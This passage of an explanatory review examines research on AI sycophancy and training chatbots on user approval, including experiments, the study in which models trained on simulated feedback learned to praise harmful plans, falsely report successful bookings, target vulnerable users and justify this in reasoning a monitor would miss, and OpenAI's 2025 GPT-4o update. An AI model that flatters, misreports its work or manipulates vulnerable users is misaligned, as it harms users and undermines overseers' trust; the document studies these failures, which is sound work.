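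Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version deferred to the user even against its own knowledge. They first ran all four versions through existing tests.

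| Version | Correct on general-knowledge questions, no pressure | Correct after a user repeatedly pushes a wrong answer | Clears both parties to the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns use different questions, so figures can only be compared within a column. The four versions had about the same knowledge but differed widely in how readily they abandoned a correct answer. The 8.7% is unsurprising because that version was instructed to back down, but the baseline's 59.6% is more worrying because it had no instruction to defer.

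Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version lower than the baseline on five-point scales, with averages of 3.76 against 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. They also felt that the objective version treated their views with less respect. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

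These results do not show that people preferred errors, because the accuracy tests were separate from the conversations, which were about matters of opinion, and participants never saw a version give up a correct answer. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, keep replies short and point out flaws without being asked, so people may have disliked its manner more than its independence. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a slight gain from extra flattery. The confidence intervals for the objective version's deficits extended roughly a quarter of a point in each direction.

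One test suggests that extra flattery might add little because, on that measure, the baseline model already had almost no room to become more flattering. When a user said that they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of non-tied comparisons, compared with 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic version and 65.2% for the objective one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had far more data. Their 1,510 American participants held about 10,000 short conversations before making decisions, mostly about money. Some talked to a baseline chatbot, which the researchers had designed to resemble ChatGPT. Others talked to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in whichever way they were leaning. The second chatbot was slightly less popular:

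- **Usefulness:** 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale.
- **Enjoyment:** 0.03 points lower on a five-point scale.
- **Wanting the same chatbot for a later task:** 1.5 percentage points lower, against an average of about 65%.

The last result is statistically weak (p < 0.10), but participants' choices could have real consequences, because the researchers carried out one for a randomly selected 1% of participants. The underlying model had about three times as large an effect. People rated GPT-5.2 above the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 for enjoyment, and asked for it again about five percentage points more often.

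The opposite change, from an agreeable chatbot to an impartial one, does seem to lower approval. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised the objectivity of its advice. Close to half the participants preferred one of the two less agreeable chatbots, which a company would miss if it looked only at the most popular option.

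### When slanted advice still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment mainly tested whether sycophantic advice makes people's choices more extreme. They used 30 standard tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings and estimating a tax bill. Participants read about a task, said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes or went straight to their decision. Each person did ten tasks, some with the baseline chatbot, some with the more sycophantic one and some with no chatbot.

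The researchers listed the considerations on each side of every task and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. Both chatbots slanted their advice towards the way the participant was leaning. Of the considerations they raised, 62% supported that side for the baseline chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one.

If people took this advice at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Without a chatbot, their final choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the one divergence that was marginally significant was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as with no chatbot.

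Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and few expected this. Most (84.7%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% expected its advice to push people's choices apart. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have exaggerated the experts' pessimism by defining sycophancy and asking about it before asking for the main prediction.

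They suggest that people learn something from the chatbot and allow for its slant. A simplified version of their model shows how this could work. Suppose that two users start with different estimates of the best choice, *μ₁* and a lower one, *μ₂*. The chatbot has useful information *x* but shifts its advice by *s* towards each user's leaning, so the first user receives *x + s* and the second *x − s*. Both expect a shift of *ŝ*, correct for it, and give the result a weight of *k* against their own estimate. The gap between their final choices is

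(1 − k)(μ₁ − μ₂) + 2k(s − ŝ)

If the users judge the slant correctly, *s* equals *ŝ*, the second term disappears, and the advice brings them closer together however slanted it is. Slant pushes them apart only to the extent that it exceeds what they expected. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence. It would also explain why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, since they should have a better idea of what to expect.

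However, Rathje and colleagues' participants saw validating chatbots as unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described theirs as objective or fair. People who hold these views are unlikely to be consciously correcting for a slant. A simpler explanation is that 38% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised went against the user, and some of these were new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence about the cause is exploratory and mostly correlational, so it is not conclusive.

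Two people can also converge on a bad decision, so convergence doesn't always mean improvement. In the tasks with a correct answer, though, the baseline chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can be measurably sycophantic and still leave people better informed than they would be without it.

These results conflict less with the experiments on politics and personal disputes than they first appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. In both studies, the ordinary chatbot did not push people towards extremes, and extra sycophancy had a worse effect than ordinary behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann do not rule out harm where a person's identity is at stake, and they name politics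 and conflict between groups as possible examples. Their tasks, such as deciding how much to invest, also gave participants little reason to seek comfort, whereas someone who has just fallen out with a sister has more need to hear that they are a good person.

The other evidence on benefit is mixed. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the baseline, but the finished emails did not differ detectably in quality. The tasks were easy, such as complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones, and honest criticism may matter more for harder ones.

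Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the affirming chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others and showed no gain in intellectual humility. The lower satisfaction was statistically linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Ratings given after each conversation would capture how helpful people found the chatbot, but not this lower satisfaction with their social lives.

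### How agreeable the models on the market are

If companies were competing to make their models more agreeable, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by sending the 60 opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each of the 30 tasks had two messages, one leaning each way.

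Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but 73.5% of the models were less slanted than the baseline chatbot, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic chatbot. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the share of supporting considerations has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not statistically significant. Separate measures of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

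This counts against the idea that approval steadily makes each generation more sycophantic. It fits better with an early rise that then levelled off, although there are too few early models to be sure. The comparison covered only first replies, so it did not test whether newer models give way more or less easily when a user pushes back, which is where Naveed and Fain's baseline lost much of its accuracy. All the models also received the same instructions, without the memory features or company instructions that shape the products people use. In about a quarter of cases, the reply contained no relevant considerations, and the researchers counted these replies as evenly balanced, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

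### How the results fit together

The experiments differ in what they compared the agreeable chatbot with, and this explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Subject and length | Approval of the agreeable chatbot | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving replies | Personal conflicts; one reply or one chat | Higher | Less willing to make amends |
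| Rathje and colleagues | Challenging chatbot | Politics; brief chats | Higher | More extreme and certain |
| Hall and Hart | Challenging and default chatbots | Relationships; one chat | Higher than challenging, similar to default | Felt they learned less than with the challenging chatbot |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective and default versions | Policy and emails; one session | Higher than objective, no clear difference from default | No detectable difference in writing |
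| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default chatbot and no chatbot | 30 kinds of decision; one session | Slightly lower than default | Less convergence than with default |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging chatbots, and no chatbot | Personal advice; up to three weeks | Higher than neutral or challenging | Less satisfied with social life than with neutral |

Approval generally rises as a chatbot moves from challenging the user to behaving as current products do, then levels off or falls slightly as it becomes more agreeable than that. People seem to dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, but not to want more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement users like best.

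The second premise therefore holds over part of the range. In the earlier calculation, training amplified agreement whenever the agreeing answer scored higher than the correction. The experiments suggest that users prefer ordinary agreement to a noticeably more critical chatbot, but have little preference between ordinary and extra agreement. Training on approval would then work against attempts to make a model less sycophantic, but would not make it flatter users without limit. That weakens one reason to expect rival companies to compete by flattering users. Users could still be misinformed, however, if the level of agreement they like is also the level at which Naveed and Fain's baseline gave up so many correct answers.

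The levelling-off might apply to obvious flattery and not to an answer that leaves out an awkward fact. The researchers made their chatbots more sycophantic by instructing them to be, and people may notice sycophancy produced this way. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Sun and Wang varied separately whether it moved towards the user's opinion and whether it paid compliments. People could often tell when it was too ingratiating. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the same experiment as finding that agreement without flattery increased trust. As the earlier example of the gushing answers showed, training on approval can still favour quieter agreement when people dislike crude flattery.

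These experiments also don't measure retention, meaning whether users keep using a product. Most lasted a single session and asked people whether they would return, before they could find out how the advice had turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, by following people for three weeks. Participants felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, while their mood after each conversation and their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. But they had agreed to take part and could not switch to another chatbot, so their attendance is weak evidence of who would have stayed by choice. Measuring that requires a product people are free to leave and a company that tracks whether they do, as OpenAI did when it tested updates to ChatGPT in 2025.

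## Experiments that train models on user feedback

Surveys and existing preference data show what people like. To learn how training for approval affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the training signal and observe the results. An early experiment of this kind also measured whether people came back.

### Rewarding a chatbot for keeping its users

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these conversations more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, further trained on novels. It typically wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to send. The reward model was trained on the app's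 records to predict whether a user would carry on talking, whether they would keep the reply instead of asking for another, or both. The company gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
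| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Choosing replies to prolong the conversation increased its length the most but retention the least. Engagement also depends on more than the text, since an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by about 3%.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which means little for a fictional character. They selected among the chatbot's replies without changing its weights. Nie and colleagues at Meta later used similar predictions to choose training examples.

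### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The founding experiment on training with user feedback is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and rewarded it only for pleasing simulated users. These were other language models with instructions to react as the user would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Each round of training had four steps:

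1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the model's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

KTO suits this kind of data because it needs only good and bad examples, not pairs of answers to the same prompt. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

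| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket or table | Apparent success, since the user could not see that the booking tool had failed | Report a successful booking, or steer the user away from booking |
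| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying gambling | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy-style example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit is thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained model calls the plan clever. Praising this plan is much more serious than agreeing with a mistaken belief, but the same kind of reward produced both behaviours.

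Llama started out behaving well in almost every conversation, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is surprisingly fast given the earlier calculation, in which training with β = 0.1 raised a model's rate of agreement from 0.1% to only 0.7%. The repeated rounds may explain the difference. If each round penalises distance from the latest model instead of the original one, the odds of the rewarded behaviour multiply by about 7.4 each time, and four rounds would raise the rate from 0.1% to about 75%.

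Williams and colleagues also point to news coverage of a man who died by suicide after talking to a Chai chatbot. They think the published screenshots resemble their own results and that engagement training could explain what the chatbot wrote. This is a conjecture, since they had no evidence about the cause.

### How training singles out vulnerable users

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues trained a model on feedback from a mix of users. Some, whom they call "gameable", would reward such encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

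The model could learn whom to target during training. Its replies varied, and occasionally one encouraged the user, which gameable users rated highly and others rated poorly. Each message came with notes on the user's background, which for gameable users included a trait such as trusting the chatbot too readily. KTO adjusts the probability of a reply given the text that precedes it, so training made encouragement more likely after notes that included such a trait and less likely after other notes.

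A simple calculation shows when this pays. Suppose encouragement gains *a* points of approval from a gameable user and loses *b* points from anyone else. If *q* is the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the conversation so far, encouragement raises expected approval when

qa > (1 − q)b

If *a* equals *b*, training rewards the behaviour only when *q* exceeds 50%. For a model that treats all users alike, *q* is 2%, so training would discourage the behaviour. But suppose a certain kind of note appears for 90% of gameable users and 1% of the rest. About 65% of users with that note would be gameable, so training would reward the model for encouraging users who have it.

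The cue a model uses to target users can be arbitrary. In a follow-up experiment, the two groups' notes differed only in whether they mentioned a liking for red or for blue, and the model learned to target the group that liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

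However, these follow-ups used equal numbers of gameable and other users, which makes targeting much easier. In the calculation above, any cue that is more common among gameable users is enough for targeting when they are half the population, but when they are 2%, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The experiment with 2% gameable users included a very clear cue. Real users may sometimes reveal as much through a chatbot's memory of past conversations, but nobody knows how often.

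Averages can hide this behaviour. If every reply to the gameable 2% of users were harmful and every other reply were fine, the overall harm rate would be only 2%, while average approval would rise. Standard tests can miss the behaviour altogether because their questions contain no cue. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Even the models trained only on gameable users often showed no change. More recent work, such as *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), looks for ways to measure and detect manipulation aimed at people's vulnerabilities.

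### Adding safety data and judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed examples from safety datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

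The second remedy, tested in four versions, used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. One version also used the removed conversations as negative examples. The judges often helped, but no version worked best in every task. In the booking task, a judge stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The judge frequently missed this, although its instructions explained that the user could not see the tool's errors.

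Missed cases only partly explain the harmful behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. This fits the earlier point that training favours whatever earns approval without triggering a detector.

Reading a model's reasoning may not solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying to a gameable user, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that looked for stated ill intent would have found little. Researchers dispute how closely this written reasoning matches the process that produces the reply.

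### Simulated users, small models and strong optimisation

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects training but not how many people give it. They concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They respond that a small minority of gameable users is enough to produce harmful behaviour, but this depends on how clearly those users differ from the rest. Experiments that train models on simulated buyers and voters have a similar weakness.

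Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. That is small by current standards. A larger model might become less harmful because it retains its safety training better, or more harmful because it detects subtler cues about which users' feedback can be gamed.

The optimisation was also stronger and narrower than a company would probably choose, because user approval was the only reward and training continued until approval stopped rising. On the other hand, the conversations were short. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the process became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. They therefore could not test whether a model would learn to influence someone gradually over weeks of conversation.

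### When neither the model nor the grader can see the answer

Williams and colleagues had no real users and cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as support because it involved real people, but that support is now weaker.

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models more convincing but no better at their tasks. They found this both when models answered questions about long stories, which they tested with two different reward models, and when models wrote programs.

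| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests people wrote.

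Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. (Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.) The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code also gave the reward model none of the story. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound correct but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

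Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that the missing text was the main reason the original model did not improve.

The researchers who checked the study reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that its code cut off about 30% of the problems. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. That is a reasonable argument for limiting what the grader sees, but it does not explain why the model being trained should have to answer without the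 story.

The procedure was therefore less standard than Wen and colleagues presented it as. Their results still show that people can become easier to mislead when a model trains on a reward that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, which supports the first premise of the argument. They are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model has the information it needs and the reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues limit their doubts to training on paid raters' judgements and accept that training on user feedback has misled people in deployed products.

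### Real users and their hearts

In the best published follow-up with real users, Han and colleagues at Meta tested their three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, each on at least a million prompts from the public. The version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained only for helpfulness and safety, and the version trained with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

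The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the reward for hearts was too strong, the model also began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they leave, so a goodbye is an easy way to get one. Scores for helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. The hearts were biased against safety because people rarely react warmly to a refusal, even an appropriate one. Filtering out some of these examples hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

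These side effects are much milder than those in the simulations. The other rewards probably limited them, and hearts had a modest weight. But average helpfulness and safety scores could also miss harm to a small group, so the experiment does not rule out targeting, although it gives no sign of it. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train ChatGPT in 2025 is another test of the idea on real users.

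*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model trained on it give incorrect information to everyone.

### Whether warmth must cost accuracy

If training on hearts makes a model warmer, the effect of warmth on accuracy matters even when nobody intends to reward errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this effect without user feedback. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

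The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The size of the increase depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
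| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract is larger than the average rise on any of the four tests.

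Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, with changes ranging from 3 points more to 13 points fewer. The warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

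Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of the decline. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, once with ChatGPT's replies rewritten to be warmer and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies often lowered scores just as much. The smaller Llama's score on common falsehoods fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. On trivia, the warm version lost more (0.06 against 0.02). They conclude that most of the decline comes from a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

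This does not explain why cold replies to the same conversations were harmless in the earlier study. ChatGPT's original replies may have been poor examples to imitate, and rewriting them in a cold style may have removed some of their faults. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations. Neither study shows which difference matters.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment provides more evidence on whether the accuracy loss is avoidable. They built a smaller dataset that resembled the tests and matched the tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user was wrong and warm for emotional support. A second version was warm throughout. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared with both versions, so a model can be trained to sound warm without most of that loss.

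For all three models, the uniformly warm version still scored below the tone-matched one on a test of whether pressure makes models contradict the answers they otherwise give. The scores were 0.27 against 0.42 for Llama, 0.22 against 0.51 for Qwen and 0.55 against 0.62 for DeepSeek. On a separate test, tone matching left most of Llama's answers sycophantic, raising the non-sycophantic share from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

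Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. In the title of their 2025 preprint, they wrote that such training "makes them less reliable", but in the published title they wrote only that it "can reduce accuracy". The later evidence supports the more cautious wording. A developer can teach a model to comfort someone who is sad and still correct their mistake, but this takes training examples or rewards that distinguish comfort from agreement, and a heart reaction to a message does not show which of these the user liked.

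## The GPT-4o updates of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The laboratory experiments could not show whether people keep using an agreeable chatbot that they are free to leave, but OpenAI had tested this before it released the update. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Newspapers later added details from current and former employees, many of them unnamed.

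According to the longer account, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as complimenting them. Four former US government technologists collected users' reports in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), including reports that ChatGPT had praised a deliberately disgusting business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that during an hour-long conversation it began to insist that the user was a messenger from God. Such reports show how bad the answers could get, but not how common bad answers were, because people share the most extreme ones.

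### What OpenAI changed in training

Since launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tried many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback and memory and gave it more recent data, among other things. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

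OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it did not describe this signal or give its weight. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they could have pushed the model towards agreement. Adding them to the reward could also have reduced the influence of any signals that discouraged agreement.

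OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The earlier formula shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a correction 0.20 higher than an agreeing answer, and each of two changes shifts the scores by 0.12 towards agreement. The model starts by agreeing with mistaken users 20% of the time, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 0.05.

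| Changes included | Reward for agreeing, relative to correcting | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.20 | 0.5% |
| Either one alone | −0.08 | 5% |
| Both | +0.04 | 36% |

Either change alone would leave the model agreeing less often than it did before training, but the two together pass the break-even point, and training starts to make the model agree more often. Real adjustments interact in more complicated ways, and a change to memory may not affect the reward at all. Still, a company that approves each adjustment separately has not tested their combined effect in the model it is about to release.

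The two accounts differ on the role of the ratings. In the first, OpenAI presented thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models and said that this update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it presented the reward based on them as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to choose training examples, as Meta did. The fault would then lie in how the company used the ratings, or how much weight it gave them, rather than in collecting them. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, gave a similar explanation on Reddit, telling users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated their feedback.

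### Head-to-head choices in earlier versions

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had used these choices to train earlier versions of GPT-4o, and that staff called the method "local user preference optimization". OpenAI's own accounts of the April update mention side-by-side choices only as something it measures in A/B tests.

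A user's choice between two answers is in one respect better training data than a thumbs rating, because both answers respond to the same message from the same person, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. A thumbs up involves no such comparison, and may reflect a cheerful user or an easy question as much as a good answer. But if users prefer answers that agree with them, the cleaner data only trains the model more efficiently to agree.

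The people who make these choices also wrote the questions, and they often hold the mistaken beliefs the answers should correct. This is also true of visitors to Chatbot Arena, who favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims more than any other group did.

If the Journal is right, user approval had already shaped GPT-4o before the April update added a second approval signal. This would help explain why, as OpenAI acknowledged, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while" before the update. It would also mean that user approval still influenced the model after OpenAI withdrew the update. However, nobody outside the company knows how much weight the head-to-head choices had, or what other rewards OpenAI combined with them.

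### The decision to release it

OpenAI's review included automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model to see whether it felt right, which they called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked for serious harm by malicious users and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The review ended with a small A/B test.

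No stage included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, already prohibited sycophancy. Georgetown Law points out that sycophancy tests were already publicly available. It also lists cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and, according to the Financial Times, to the time it spent on safety testing. These cuts may have made the company less careful, but spending longer on the same tests would not necessarily have revealed sycophancy, because none of them measured it.

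The automated tests generally looked good, and OpenAI said the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that staff called the candidate HH and that users who tried it returned more often. According to *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Slashdot's summary of the Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled them when the A/B test showed that people kept coming back.

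OpenAI and the Times agree that favourable user data outweighed staff doubts, but they differ on how specific those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model "slightly off" and were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The Times described the model as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users "with over-the-top language". Testers who objected to that tone were objecting to sycophancy, even if they did not call it that.

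The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings in its A/B tests, and it had just trained the model to earn them. A model trained this way should get better ratings even if nothing else has improved. Return visits are a more independent measure, but they can also rise when a model flatters people. At Meta, an A/B test exposed the problem with version 12 because engagement fell, whereas HH's results on approval and return visits both supported release.

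The A/B test of the update is the only evidence so far that people returned more often to a noticeably more sycophantic ChatGPT. The increase seems to conflict with the experiments in which extra agreement did not raise approval of a chatbot. But the test compared the whole update with the previous version, so people may have returned for the better memory or the more recent data. Without the size of the increase or the length of the test, it is impossible to tell whether flattery gained ChatGPT many loyal users or made almost no difference.

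The update had good results, but some of OpenAI's experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI decided to release it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had expected users to notice little and did not announce the update in advance. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. That night they changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

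Many of the most vocal users had objected to the flattery, which counts against the idea that people want as much of it as possible. Their reaction could differ from the A/B test results because the two measured different things. The test averaged the behaviour of everyone in it, including people who barely noticed the change, whereas a small proportion of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could produce a great many complaints. People in the test also saw only their own conversations, and a user might welcome praise for a business plan until they saw screenshots of the same chatbot praising a terrible one.

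OpenAI's first explanation was that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users might give compliments a thumbs up at first but find them irritating a few days later. If so, a longer test might have caught the problem without any special measure of sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published data showing that approval of the update fell as people used it more.

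The backlash is weaker evidence about milder sycophancy. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but critics had already called that version sycophantic. The episode therefore fits the pattern in the experiments, where people disliked both a much more critical chatbot and one that was too obviously ingratiating. It gives no reason to think that a chatbot between those two extremes is accurate.

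### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

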